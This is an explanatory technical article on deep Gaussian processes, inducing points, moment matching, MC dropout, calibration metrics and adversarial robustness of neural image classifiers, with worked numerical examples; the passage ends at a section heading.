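# Deep Gaussian processes as deterministic uncertainty estimators for robust neural classifiers

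## What are Gaussian processes, adversarial examples and calibration?

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians use it to predict an unknown quantity from a limited set of measurements. Each prediction consists of a best estimate and a variance that grows with distance from the measurements. An ordinary neural classifier doesn't provide such a variance. Its last step, the softmax, turns the network's raw scores (logits) into class probabilities that sum to one, and people often treat the largest probability as the network's confidence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explained why this is a mistake. Logits extrapolated beyond the training data can be large, and the softmax then returns a probability near 1 for an input unlike anything in the training set.

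Deep Gaussian processes (DGPs) stack Gaussian processes (GPs) in layers, like the layers of a neural network. Related models put a single GP on top of an ordinary network. Both can compute a variance by formula in one pass. The same input therefore always gives the same variance, so researchers call this deterministic uncertainty. Better-known methods average over many randomised passes. Some researchers have hoped that a classifier with a deterministic variance would also be harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to change the classifier's answer. Evaluating this idea requires some Bayesian statistics and some terminology from research on attacks.

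### The posterior, and one worked example

The defining property of a GP is that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients fix the whole process: a mean function m(x) = E[f(x)], which most authors set to zero, and a kernel, or covariance function,

k(x, x′) = E[(f(x) − m(x))(f(x′) − m(x′))].

The kernel determines how strongly the function's value at x constrains its value at x′. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, x′) = a² exp(−(x − x′)²/2l²), with amplitude a and length scale l. Damianou and Lawrence (2012) note in *Deep Gaussian Processes* that the RBF kernel forces the functions to be infinitely smooth, an assumption that is sometimes wrong.

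Suppose there are N training inputs with observed values y, each equal to the true function value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write K for the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x) for the vector of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the observations gives another Gaussian at x, with

mean μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

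variance s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) is the standard textbook treatment. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The posterior variance at x is the prior variance k(x, x) minus a term that is larger when the data are more informative about f at x.

The observed values y do not appear in the variance formula. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) states that the posterior covariance depends on the sampling locations and the kernel, but not on the prior mean or the noisy evaluations. Labels still affect the variance indirectly, because practitioners usually choose the length scale and noise level by maximising the marginal likelihood of the observations (the probability of the data with the function averaged out). Once those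 settings are fixed, the variance depends on where the data lie, not on whether neighbouring data points agree.

Take an RBF kernel with length scale 1 and amplitude 1, and a single noise-free observation at x = 0. Then K is the number 1, k(x) is exp(−x²/2), and the variance reduces to

s²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²).

The variance is about 0.01 at x = 0.1, 0.63 at x = 1 and 0.9999 at x = 3, where it has almost returned to the prior variance of 1. If the observed value was 2, the mean at those inputs is 1.99, 1.21 and 0.02, so it approaches the prior mean of zero. The variances don't depend on the observed value and would be the same if it were 200. A second observation at x = 1 reduces the variance at x = 0.5 from 0.22 to 0.03. The rise in uncertainty with distance from the training data is called distance awareness, and people want neural networks to have it too. The distance is relative to the length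 scale and is measured in whatever space the kernel uses. For images, distance between raw pixel values is a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing.

Class labels are not Gaussian, so GP classifiers usually give each class a latent GP and pass the latent values through a softmax. The exact posterior then has no closed form. Damianou and Lawrence mention expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior piece by piece, as a common remedy. A GP classifier can therefore be deterministic even though its posterior is approximate.

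### Why exact inference is expensive, and what inducing points do

Both formulas require solving a linear system in an N × N matrix. This is usually done by Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. The number of operations grows as N³, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the matrix has 3.6 billion entries (about 29 gigabytes in double precision), and N³ is about 2 × 10¹⁴. *Taking the GP Out of the Loop* (2025) reports that modern iterative solvers reduce the key computations to roughly N². That is still a lot of computation when N is in the millions.

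Inducing points are the usual way out. The idea is to pick M locations Z, with M much smaller than N, and let the function's values u at those locations stand in for the whole training set. The training procedure keeps a Gaussian distribution over u, with mean m and covariance S, and adjusts m, S and the locations themselves. Its objective is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which rewards fitting the data and penalises straying from the prior. Predictions then follow from formulas of the same shape as before:

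mean k_Z(x)ᵀ K_Z⁻¹ m

variance k(x, x) − k_Z(x)ᵀ K_Z⁻¹ (K_Z − S) K_Z⁻¹ k_Z(x),

where K_Z and k_Z(x) hold kernel values involving the inducing points only. The cost falls to the order of NM². With M = 500 on MNIST that is about 14,000 times smaller than N³. In a DGP with L layers it becomes NLM², as *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (2016) reports.

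The drawback is that the variance now rises with distance from the inducing points, which only summarise the training data. If a region holds training examples but has no inducing point nearby, the model returns close to the prior variance there, as it would if the region held no data. Whether this matters in practice depends on how well the optimiser places the points.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the sampling methods

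Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves. For example, a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 stays ambiguous no matter how many clean digits are in the training set. GP regression separates the two, since the variance of a new observation is s²(x) + σ², where s²(x) is the epistemic part and σ² is the noise. The distinction is less clear in other models. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as aleatoric under one model class and epistemic under another.

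A Bayesian neural network (BNN) goes after epistemic uncertainty by putting a probability distribution over the network's weights w. Given training data D, it predicts with the average

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

If many different weight settings fit the data but give different predictions for x, the average prediction spreads out. The integral that defines this average has no closed form for any network of useful size. Variational methods replace the posterior p(w | D) with a simpler distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior, but requires much more computation. Both methods normally make a prediction by drawing several sets of weights and running the network once for each. BNNs are also closely related to GPs. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s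 that a network with one hidden layer and random weights converges to a GP as the layer becomes infinitely wide.

MC dropout estimates a neural network's uncertainty with relatively little computation. Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step to prevent overfitting, and is normally turned off at test time. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran T passes with fresh random masks, and used the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. In regression, the variance is the sample variance of the T outputs plus a constant 1/τ for observation noise, where τ = pl²/2Nλ, p is the probability of keeping a unit, l is a prior length scale, N is the number of data points and λ is the weight decay. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. The extra passes increase the total computation, but they can run in parallel, so the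 waiting time need not grow.

One of their demonstrations used about 200 measurements of atmospheric CO₂ from the Mauna Loa observatory and a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. Far beyond the training period, standard dropout predicted an absurd value with no indication that it was unreliable. MC dropout and a GP with an RBF-type kernel also predicted absurd values, but with wide uncertainty bands. This is about as much as one can ask of an uncertainty estimate, though the test was small and one-dimensional.

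Later work has criticised MC dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg report that it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training distribution, because its random masks explore only the neighbourhood of a single solution. The dropout rate also controls both the strength of regularisation and the size of the reported uncertainty, and the best value for one may not suit the other. Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles, which train several networks separately (five is common) and average them, as the de facto gold standard. An ensemble is deterministic once trained, but it requires a full network for each member.

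### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy: among all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n test predictions into bins by confidence, compares average accuracy with average confidence in each bin B, and takes the weighted average gap:

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|.

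Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 540 right, then makes 400 at 60% confidence and gets 260 right. It is overconfident by five percentage points in the first group and underconfident by five in the second, so the ECE is 0.05. If both groups are put into one wide bin, average confidence is 81%, accuracy is 80%, and the ECE drops to 0.01, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Gillis and Trappenberg list this sensitivity to binning among the reasons why measuring calibration is delicate. It also makes ECE values from papers with different binning only loosely comparable.

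A useless model can also have a low ECE. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives every class 10% is perfectly calibrated. So authors often report the log likelihood as well, which is the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, or its negative (NLL), for which lower is better. Giving the right label 90% adds 0.11 to the sum being averaged for the NLL, while giving it 1% adds 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Gal and Ghahramani point out that when the log likelihood is used in regression, too large a noise estimate incurs a penalty everywhere, and too small a one amplifies every error in the mean. NLL mixes accuracy with calibration, so a better score doesn't show which of them improved.

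All these measures are averages over a sampled test set, but an attacker searches for the inputs on which those averages are least informative.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong even though the change δ is small, usually too small for a person to notice or care about. Researchers most often measure δ by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel, and require this to be at most ε. Attack results are hard to interpret unless both the norm and ε are given. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, researchers often use ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) for small colour photographs.

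The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the change in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the true label. To see why this works so well, consider a linear score w·x. The attack shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by 7.8, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range.

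Networks are not linear, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and, after each, projects the result back into the permitted region around the original input:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))).

It usually starts from a random point in the region, and careful evaluators repeat it from several. Both attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model and can differentiate through it. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible perturbation, because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. Robustness is most likely to be overestimated when a model's gradients are noisy or nearly zero, since gradient attacks can then fail even when adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient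 masking, and it has invalidated the robustness claims of many published defences.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training inputs, it minimises the average of the worst loss within reach of each:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it by running an attack against the current parameters, typically a few steps of PGD, and then updates θ on the perturbed inputs. With ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as a standard one. The resulting robustness applies to the norm and radius used in training and may not carry over to others. Adversarial training also commonly reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat.

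### Robustness is not low uncertainty

Robustness, in the sense of adversarial examples, is the distance an input can move before the decision changes. Uncertainty concerns how well the data determine the prediction at the input itself. For a GP, it is easy to construct a case where an input is uncertain but far from a decision boundary, or certain but close to one.

With the kernel from the earlier example, two noise-free observations of +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 0.2 put the decision boundary at x = 0.1 if the sign of the posterior mean decides the class. An input at x = 0.09 has a posterior variance of only about 0.00005, yet moving it slightly more than 0.01 changes its class. An input at x = −3 has to move 3.1 units to change class, although its variance is 0.999, almost the full prior variance. The input that is easier to flip has the lower variance because the variance depends on where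 the observations are and not on their labels. Checking for high variance would therefore not necessarily detect an adversarial perturbation that stays close to real data. It might detect one that moves the input away from the data, provided that the kernel reflects that distance. Since the variance is a differentiable function of the input, an attacker can also try to keep it low while changing the class.

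In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) compared robustness with uncertainty in naive Bayes classifiers on tabular data such as medical records and credit applications. Robustness here means how far the learned probability distribution could be wrong before the prediction for a given case would change, rather than resistance to input changes. They ranked test cases by each measure, rejected the least reliable first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases over all rejection rates. Entropy, their uncertainty measure, gave the better ranking on eight of fourteen tasks, and the robustness measure tailored to naive Bayes did so on the other six. A weighted mixture of the two rankings was best or a close second on most tasks. The experiments included no adversarial attacks, so they don't show how uncertainty behaves under PGD, but they do suggest that each measure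 contains considerable information that the other lacks.

### Three models under one name

The phrase "deep Gaussian process" covers at least three different objects, and results for one do not automatically hold for the others.

Damianou and Lawrence introduced the term "deep Gaussian process" for a composition of GPs in which the random output of one GP is the input of the next. With two layers, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). The composite is more flexible than a single GP with the same kernel, but it is no longer Gaussian. Because the random output of f₁ appears inside the exponential of the second layer's kernel, the integral over it has no closed form. Damianou and Lawrence instead used a variational lower bound with inducing points in every layer. They also used this bound to choose the model's depth, and selected five layers for a set of only 150 digit images. Every later version still has to pass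 a distribution through a nonlinear kernel. It can do this by sampling or by moment matching, which replaces the distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

Other authors use the name for a neural network with a GP output layer. *BAARC* (Valapil, Venkataramanan and Denzler, 2026) is a recent example from Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials from the light they scatter. It measures a small part of a spectrum, reconstructs the rest, and measures next wherever the reconstruction is most uncertain. Its "Deep Gaussian Process" is a neural encoder that compresses the partial spectrum, followed by a single variational GP with inducing points. The GP reconstructs the spectrum, and a separate classifier head with MC dropout identifies the material. The GP still draws posterior samples, which the paper describes as a noticeable overhead. BAARC therefore tests neither a composition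 of GPs nor deterministic uncertainty in a classifier. The variant that used MC dropout throughout usually did better. On a COVID-19 dataset, it reached 89.4% accuracy after measuring 58% of the spectrum, while the GP variant reached 75.8% after measuring 69%. On complete spectra of bacteria, however, the GP variant reached 77.6% and the MC dropout variant 70.2%.

Then there is the theorem behind MC dropout. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training a network with dropout before every weight layer amounts to approximate inference in a DGP. The argument begins with a kernel built from the network's own nonlinearity g (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, for example):

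k(x, x′) = ∫ p(w) p(b) g(wᵀx + b) g(wᵀx′ + b) dw db.

Replacing the integral with an average over a finite number of random draws of w and b turns the GP into a network with one hidden unit per draw. The posterior over the weights is intractable, so the derivation approximates it with a distribution whose samples are copies of a fixed weight matrix with the weights attached to randomly chosen units set to zero. After some further approximations, minimising the divergence between this distribution and the true posterior amounts to minimising the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay. Feeding the output of one such GP into the kernel of another extends the result to deeper networks.

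MC dropout, the standard sampling-based alternative to deterministic DGPs, is thus itself derived from a DGP. However, the proof uses a different kernel from the RBF kernel of the worked example. For ReLU units without biases, it gives a prior variance of |x|²/2, which grows with distance from the origin regardless of where the training data lie. The approximating distribution is also crude, because each column of weights is either at its learned value or at zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a dropout network has the distance awareness of an RBF-based GP, and the network still needs T forward passes. A paper that compares "DGPs" with MC dropout is comparing two approximations to models of the same broad family. They differ in their kernels and in how they compute the variance, and either difference could explain the result.

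## How does a stack of Gaussian process layers carry uncertainty forward without sampling?

In a DGP, only the first layer makes predictions at inputs that are known exactly, as a single GP does. Each later layer receives the previous layer's output, which is a probability distribution, so it has to predict at an uncertain input. Methods for DGPs differ mainly in how they handle this. The most common approach draws random values and passes them through the stack. The deterministic methods replace the random draws with averages computed from a formula or with a few fixed values.

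### Why the prediction has no closed form

With two layers and one hidden unit, the model of Damianou and Lawrence for training example n is

hₙ = f₁(xₙ) + noise

yₙ = f₂(hₙ) + noise,

where f₁ and f₂ are independent GPs and nobody observes the hidden value hₙ. Practical models have several hidden units per layer, each with its own GP.

Suppose that training is over, and that each layer has a set of inducing points with a Gaussian distribution over the function values there (the inducing outputs). For a test input x, the inducing-point formulas give a Gaussian for the hidden value, with mean μ₁(x) and variance s₁²(x). For any particular hidden value h, they also give a Gaussian for the output, with mean μ₂(h) and variance s₂²(h). The prediction averages the second Gaussian over the first:

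p(y | x) = ∫ N(y; μ₂(h), s₂²(h) + σ²) N(h; μ₁(x), s₁²(x)) dh,

where N(y; m, v) is the Gaussian density with mean m and variance v. Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner (2020), in *Deep Sigma Point Processes*, describe this as a continuous mixture, with one Gaussian for every possible hidden value. With an RBF kernel, μ₂(h) is a sum of exponentials in h and itself sits inside the exponent of a Gaussian, so the integral has no closed form.

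Training has the same problem for all N hidden values at once. Lawrence and Moore, who stacked GPs in 2007, chose the single most probable value for each hidden variable, which ignores the uncertainty in those values and tends to overfit. Damianou and Lawrence gave each hidden value a Gaussian distribution and derived an exactly computable lower bound on the marginal likelihood. DGP training was thus deterministic at first, but the number of parameters grows with the data because every hidden unit needs a mean and a variance for every training example. For MNIST and 30 hidden units, that is 3.6 million parameters. *Nested Variational Compression in Deep Gaussian Processes* (Hensman and Lawrence, 2014) extended the bound to avoid this growth.

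The 2013 bound also treats each layer's input as independent of the previous layer's output. Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, argue that this probably makes the model underestimate its variance. When they optimised the bound, the layers' signal tended to vanish relative to their noise.

### The sampling answer

Salimbeni and Deisenroth gave up on a closed form. Their approximate posterior uses a Gaussian over each layer's inducing outputs, independent between layers, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The second layer's output therefore still depends on the value the first layer produced.

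What makes this practical is a property of inducing points. Once the inducing points are fixed, the distribution of one example's hidden value depends on that example's input and not on the other examples. One can therefore follow a single example through the stack without ever forming the covariance matrix of the whole dataset. A prediction takes four steps:

1. Compute μ₁(x) and s₁²(x) from the first layer's inducing points.
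2. Draw ε from a standard Gaussian and set h = μ₁(x) + ε s₁(x).
3. Treat h as a known input to the next layer, and repeat until the last layer, whose Gaussian needs no draw.
4. Do this S times and average the S final Gaussians.

Training is "doubly stochastic" because it has two sources of noise, the random draws and the random choice of a small batch of examples. Neither biases the gradient. The method scaled to a billion New York taxi journeys, and it also works for classification. On MNIST, a single GP with 100 inducing points reached 97.48% accuracy, and DGPs with two and three layers reached 98.06% and 98.11%. A single GP with 500 inducing points reached 97.9%, so adding inducing points to a single layer gave much of the same improvement.

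An average of S Gaussians can be skewed or have several peaks, which is an advantage over any method that outputs one Gaussian. But the answer changes from run to run, and the random error shrinks only as 1/√S. Reusing the same random draws would make the answer repeatable, but the error from those draws would remain.

### Moment matching

Although the integral for p(y | x) has no closed form, its mean and variance do, at least for some kernels. By the laws of total expectation and total variance,

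mean = E[μ₂(h)]

variance = E[s₂²(h)] + Var[μ₂(h)] + σ²,

with all averages over the Gaussian distribution of h. The expected variance E[s₂²(h)] measures how unsure the second layer is at a typical hidden value. The variance of the mean, Var[μ₂(h)], measures how much its prediction changes as the hidden value changes. A second layer that is sure of itself everywhere can still give an uncertain output if its function is steep and the hidden value is uncertain.

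Both quantities reduce to averages of the kernel. For an RBF kernel with amplitude a and length scale l, an inducing location z, and a hidden value with mean μ and variance s²,

E[k(h, z)] = a² (1 + s²/l²)^(−1/2) exp(−(μ − z)² / 2(l² + s²)).

The kernel, as a function of h, is a Gaussian bump of width l, and the density of h is a Gaussian of width s. The integral of their product is the kernel's average over h. It is Gaussian in the distance between the two centres, with squared width l² + s², so uncertainty about h lowers and widens the bump. *Interpretable Deep Gaussian Processes with Moments* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result for any number of dimensions. With several independent hidden units, the average is a product of one such factor per unit.

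The variance also requires the average of a product of two kernel values. If z̄ is the midpoint of z and z′,

E[k(h, z) k(h, z′)] = a⁴ (1 + 2s²/l²)^(−1/2) exp(−(z − z′)²/4l²) exp(−(μ − z̄)²/(l² + 2s²)).

Let ψ be the vector of averages E[k(h, z)] over the M inducing locations, and Ψ the M × M matrix of averaged products. As before, K_Z holds the kernel values between inducing points, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the inducing outputs. Then

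mean = ψᵀ K_Z⁻¹ m

variance = a² + σ² + tr(BΨ) − mean²,

with B = K_Z⁻¹(S + mmᵀ)K_Z⁻¹ − K_Z⁻¹.

*Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (Bui et al.) applies these formulas layer by layer. Each layer takes in a Gaussian, computes the exact mean and variance of its output, and passes on a Gaussian with that mean and variance. The method works only with kernels whose averages under a Gaussian have a closed form, such as the RBF and linear kernels. Outside DGPs, *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models* (2014) uses a variational bound to pass uncertain inputs through a GP, for example when tracking a system whose current state is only partly known.

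### A worked example, and what happens far from the data

Suppose a second layer has length scale 1, amplitude 1 and one noise-free observation of 1 at hidden value 0. For a known hidden value h, its output has mean exp(−h²/2) and variance 1 − exp(−h²). At h = 0, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.

Now let h be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula for the averaged kernel gives an output mean of 1/√2 = 0.707. The average of the squared kernel is 1/√3 = 0.577, so the expected variance is 1 − 0.577 = 0.423. The variance of the mean is 0.577 − 0.707² = 0.077. These two terms add up to a total variance of 0.5, whereas passing only the hidden mean to the second layer would give a variance of 0.

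Stacking GPs can weaken distance awareness, the property that makes a single GP attractive. The hidden Gaussian in the example, with mean 0 and variance 1, is what a zero-mean first layer with amplitude 1 returns for an input very far from its training data. A single GP would give that Gaussian as its prediction, but the two-layer stack gives mean 0.707 and variance 0.5, however far away the input is, because the hidden value, although very uncertain, often lands close to the hidden value where the second layer has data.

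One remedy is to give the inner layers a linear mean function, so that a layer's default output is a copy of its input. Salimbeni and Deisenroth introduced this to solve a related problem, that a zero-mean hidden layer tends to send many different inputs to the same hidden value, which makes training difficult. With the linear mean, an input of 3 that is far from the first layer's data gives a hidden value with mean 3 and variance 1. The example's output then has mean 0.07 and variance 0.99, close to what a single GP would give.

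For images, the mean function copies only part of the input. The hidden layers had at most 30 units, so the mean function projected the 784 pixels of an MNIST image onto the 30 directions in which the training data vary most. A change to an image that is orthogonal to all 30 directions does not affect the mean function's output. The first layer's variance can still reflect the change, but the second layer then has the same problem as in the zero-mean example.

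### Training with approximate expectation propagation

Moment matching passes uncertainty through a trained stack, but the inducing outputs first need a posterior distribution. That posterior is proportional to the prior times one likelihood term for each training example. Expectation propagation (EP) approximates each likelihood term with a Gaussian factor tₙ(u), where u stands for the inducing outputs:

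q(u) ∝ p(u) ∏ₙ tₙ(u).

To update the factor for example n, EP divides it out of q(u), leaving the cavity distribution, which is the approximation without that example. EP then multiplies the cavity by the example's true likelihood and finds the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the result. The new factor is that Gaussian divided by the cavity. The algorithm usually needs several passes over the data and is not guaranteed to converge.

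Storing the factors requires memory of order NLM² for N examples, L layers and M inducing points. For MNIST with two layers and 100 inducing points, that is about 1.2 billion numbers. Bui and colleagues replaced the N separate factors with a single average factor g(u), used N times, so that q(u) ∝ p(u) g(u)^N. This reduces the memory to about 20,000 numbers and makes the cavity the same for every example.

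With a shared cavity, EP no longer needs to cycle through the factors. Gradient ascent can directly maximise EP's approximation to the log marginal likelihood instead. The only difficult term is log Zₙ, the log probability that the cavity assigns to the observed yₙ, and moment matching through the layers approximates it. Each layer's output mean and variance are differentiable functions of its input mean and variance, so the chain rule gives the gradients through the whole stack, much as in an ordinary neural network.

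The procedure makes three approximations besides moment matching. It replaces each layer's GP with a sparse model in which function values at different inputs are independent given the inducing outputs. It approximates the posterior over the inducing outputs as Gaussian. Finally, it uses an average factor, which leads to a somewhat different solution from full EP. Training uses random batches, but prediction takes a single deterministic pass.

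Classification requires one more step, which converts the output Gaussian into a class probability. With two classes and a probit link, the probability of the positive class given latent value f is Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Averaging this over the output Gaussian gives Φ(mean/√(1 + variance)). When no such formula exists, Bui and colleagues suggest drawing samples from the output Gaussian and averaging. The usual softmax over ten classes is one such case, so a ten-class DGP with moment-matched layers needs either sampling or a further approximation at its last step.

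### A few learned points instead of random draws

Jankowiak and colleagues kept the idea of trying several hidden values but removed the randomness. A deep sigma point process (DSPP) evaluates the second layer at

h⁽ˢ⁾ = μ₁(x) + ξ⁽ˢ⁾ s₁(x), for s = 1, …, S,

and predicts a weighted mixture of the S resulting Gaussians. In the sampling method, ξ would be a fresh random draw each time. Here the points ξ⁽ˢ⁾ and their weights are the same for every input.

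Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a standard rule for integrating against a Gaussian, is a natural way to choose the points. Its three-point version uses ξ = −√3, 0 and √3 with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. In the worked example, this gives an output mean of 0.741 and a variance of 0.451, compared with the exact 0.707 and 0.5, which is a fair approximation for three evaluations. The mixture also keeps some of the distribution's shape, with two-thirds of the probability exactly at 1 and the rest in a broad Gaussian around 0.22.

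The rule becomes unusable with many hidden units, because a grid with S points per unit has S^W points for W units. Three points each for 30 units would require about 2 × 10¹⁴ evaluations. Jankowiak and colleagues instead used S points in total, each specifying a position for every hidden unit, so the number of evaluations stays at S regardless of width. They learned the positions and weights during training. On eight regression datasets, this rule with ten points ranked ahead of two learned grid rules with three points per unit, though all three rules performed similarly overall.

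Once the points are free parameters, the mixture no longer approximates the DGP integral, and is not meant to. A DSPP is a separate model built from the DGP's mean and variance functions. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the data under the model's own predictions, plus a term that keeps the inducing outputs close to their prior. Doing the same for a DGP with random samples would give a biased objective, because the logarithm of a noisy average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true value.

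The change of objective affects what the variance means. In the ELBO of a single GP with inducing points, an example contributes log N(y; μ(x), σ²) − s²(x)/2σ², so the variance s²(x) is only a penalty. The DSPP objective instead adds s²(x) to the variance of the Gaussian, giving N(y; μ(x), s²(x) + σ²). Suppose the model misses a training value by 2 and σ² = 1. Raising s² from 0 to 3 lowers the example's ELBO contribution from −2 to −3.5, leaving out a shared constant. In the predictive likelihood, the same change raises the contribution from −2 to about −1.2. The DSPP can therefore learn a large variance wherever its errors are large, including errors that come from noisy labels. This can help calibration, but the variance is then no longer purely epistemic. "Deep Sigma Point Processes" measures calibration on regression data and leaves classification to future work.

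### Replacing the whole stack with one GP

Lu and colleagues applied moments to the DGP prior, before any training data enter. For two RBF layers with zero means, they derived the exact covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x′:

k_eff(x, x′) = a₂² / √(1 + 2(a₁²/l₂²)[1 − exp(−|x − x′|²/2l₁²)]),

with subscripts 1 and 2 for the two layers. They then used an ordinary GP with this kernel in place of the DGP. Its predictions come from the standard formulas and require no sampling. A third layer already needed an additional approximation, because the exact average of the two-layer kernel appears to have no closed form.

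As x and x′ move apart, the kernel k_eff levels off above zero. With all amplitudes and length scales equal to 1, its limit is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. After a single noise-free observation, a GP with this kernel therefore has a variance of at most 0.67, however far the input is from that observation, although its prior variance is 1.

Lu and colleagues used fourth moments to show that a GP with the same covariance as the DGP still differs from it. In the same setting, for two distant inputs, the expected product of the squared outputs is 1.89 under the DGP prior and 1.67 under the matching GP. The DGP has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values at different inputs occur together more often. The gap closes when the first layer's amplitude is small compared with the second layer's length scale, but the hidden layer then contributes little. Replacing the DGP with a GP also removes the hidden layer's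 ability to adapt to the data. A trained DGP can stretch one region of the input space and compress another, whereas the GP's kernel has only a few adjustable constants.

### What the Gaussian approximation loses

For a two-layer DGP with independent hidden units, moment matching gives the exact mean and variance of the output, given the distributions over the inducing outputs. Only the shape of the output distribution is wrong. In the worked example, the true distribution peaks sharply at 1 and has a long tail towards lower values, with a skewness of −0.83, while the Gaussian that replaces it is symmetric around 0.707.

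In a deeper stack, an error in the shape of one layer's output distribution can cause an error in the mean of the next layer's output. With a third layer identical to the second, moment matching gives an output mean of 0.691, while numerical integration gives 0.668.

The distortion can be much worse when the true distribution has several modes. Suppose a second layer has learned a steep step, returning −1 for negative hidden values and +1 for positive ones, and the hidden value has a Gaussian distribution centered at 0. The true output is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The matched Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, so its density is highest at 0, a value the layer almost never produces. A third layer would then be evaluated mostly around 0.

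Giving each unit only its own mean and variance also discards the correlation between units. Suppose two output units share the hidden value of the worked example, and at hidden value 0 one has an observation of 1 and the other an observation of −1. Their means move in opposite directions as h changes, so their covariance is −0.077. The difference between the two outputs, which would decide the class in a two-class model, therefore has a variance of 1.155, whereas the diagonal approximation gives 1. Bui and colleagues derived a version that keeps the full covariance matrix, but did not use it in their experiments because it requires more computation.

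These losses don't always change the final answer much. In the worked example with the probit link, the moment-matched Gaussian gives a class probability of 0.718, compared with 0.728 from numerical integration over the true distribution. Ignoring the uncertainty in the hidden value h gives 0.841. Random sampling of h would need about 100 draws to make its typical error as small as the error from moment matching. However, the example is close to a best case because it has only one hidden unit and one smooth bump.

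### Evidence that DGP posteriors are not Gaussian

All of the figures above assume that the distribution over the inducing outputs is Gaussian. Havasi, Hernández-Lobato and Murillo-Fuentes (2018) tested that assumption in *Inference in Deep Gaussian Processes using Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. Their sampler explores the posterior over the inducing outputs by simulating a particle with momentum and friction, using gradients from small batches of data.

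The first test was a toy problem for which a two-layer DGP has two equally good solutions. Doubly stochastic variational inference found only one, which depended on its starting point, while the sampler found both. The second test took 100 randomly chosen inducing outputs for each regression dataset and checked their samples for excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's. At a significance threshold of 10⁻⁵, corrected for the number of tests, every dataset had some inducing outputs that were clearly not Gaussian. Histograms of a few of these showed several peaks.

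The direction of this result is convincing, but the p-values deserve some caution because kurtosis tests generally assume independent draws, and successive draws from such a sampler are correlated. A small p-value also doesn't show how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The test concerns the inducing outputs, whereas moment matching makes its additional assumption about the outputs of each layer. The finding therefore counts equally against doubly stochastic variational inference and approximate EP, since both use a Gaussian for the inducing outputs.

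Some of the extra modes are harmless. Lu and colleagues proved that with zero-mean layers, flipping the sign of all hidden values in a layer leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Every solution therefore has mirror images, which give the posterior several modes. An approximation can find just one of a mirrored pair without changing the predictions, because the next layer flips along with the hidden values. Only modes that give different predictions matter for the reported uncertainty, and the kurtosis test doesn't distinguish them from mirror images.

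On MNIST, the more faithful posterior made little difference to accuracy. Havasi and colleagues report 98.0% for their three-layer model and 97.8% for the variational one. A variational model with separate inducing points for the mean and the variance reached 98.1%.

### Small gains in the first classification tests

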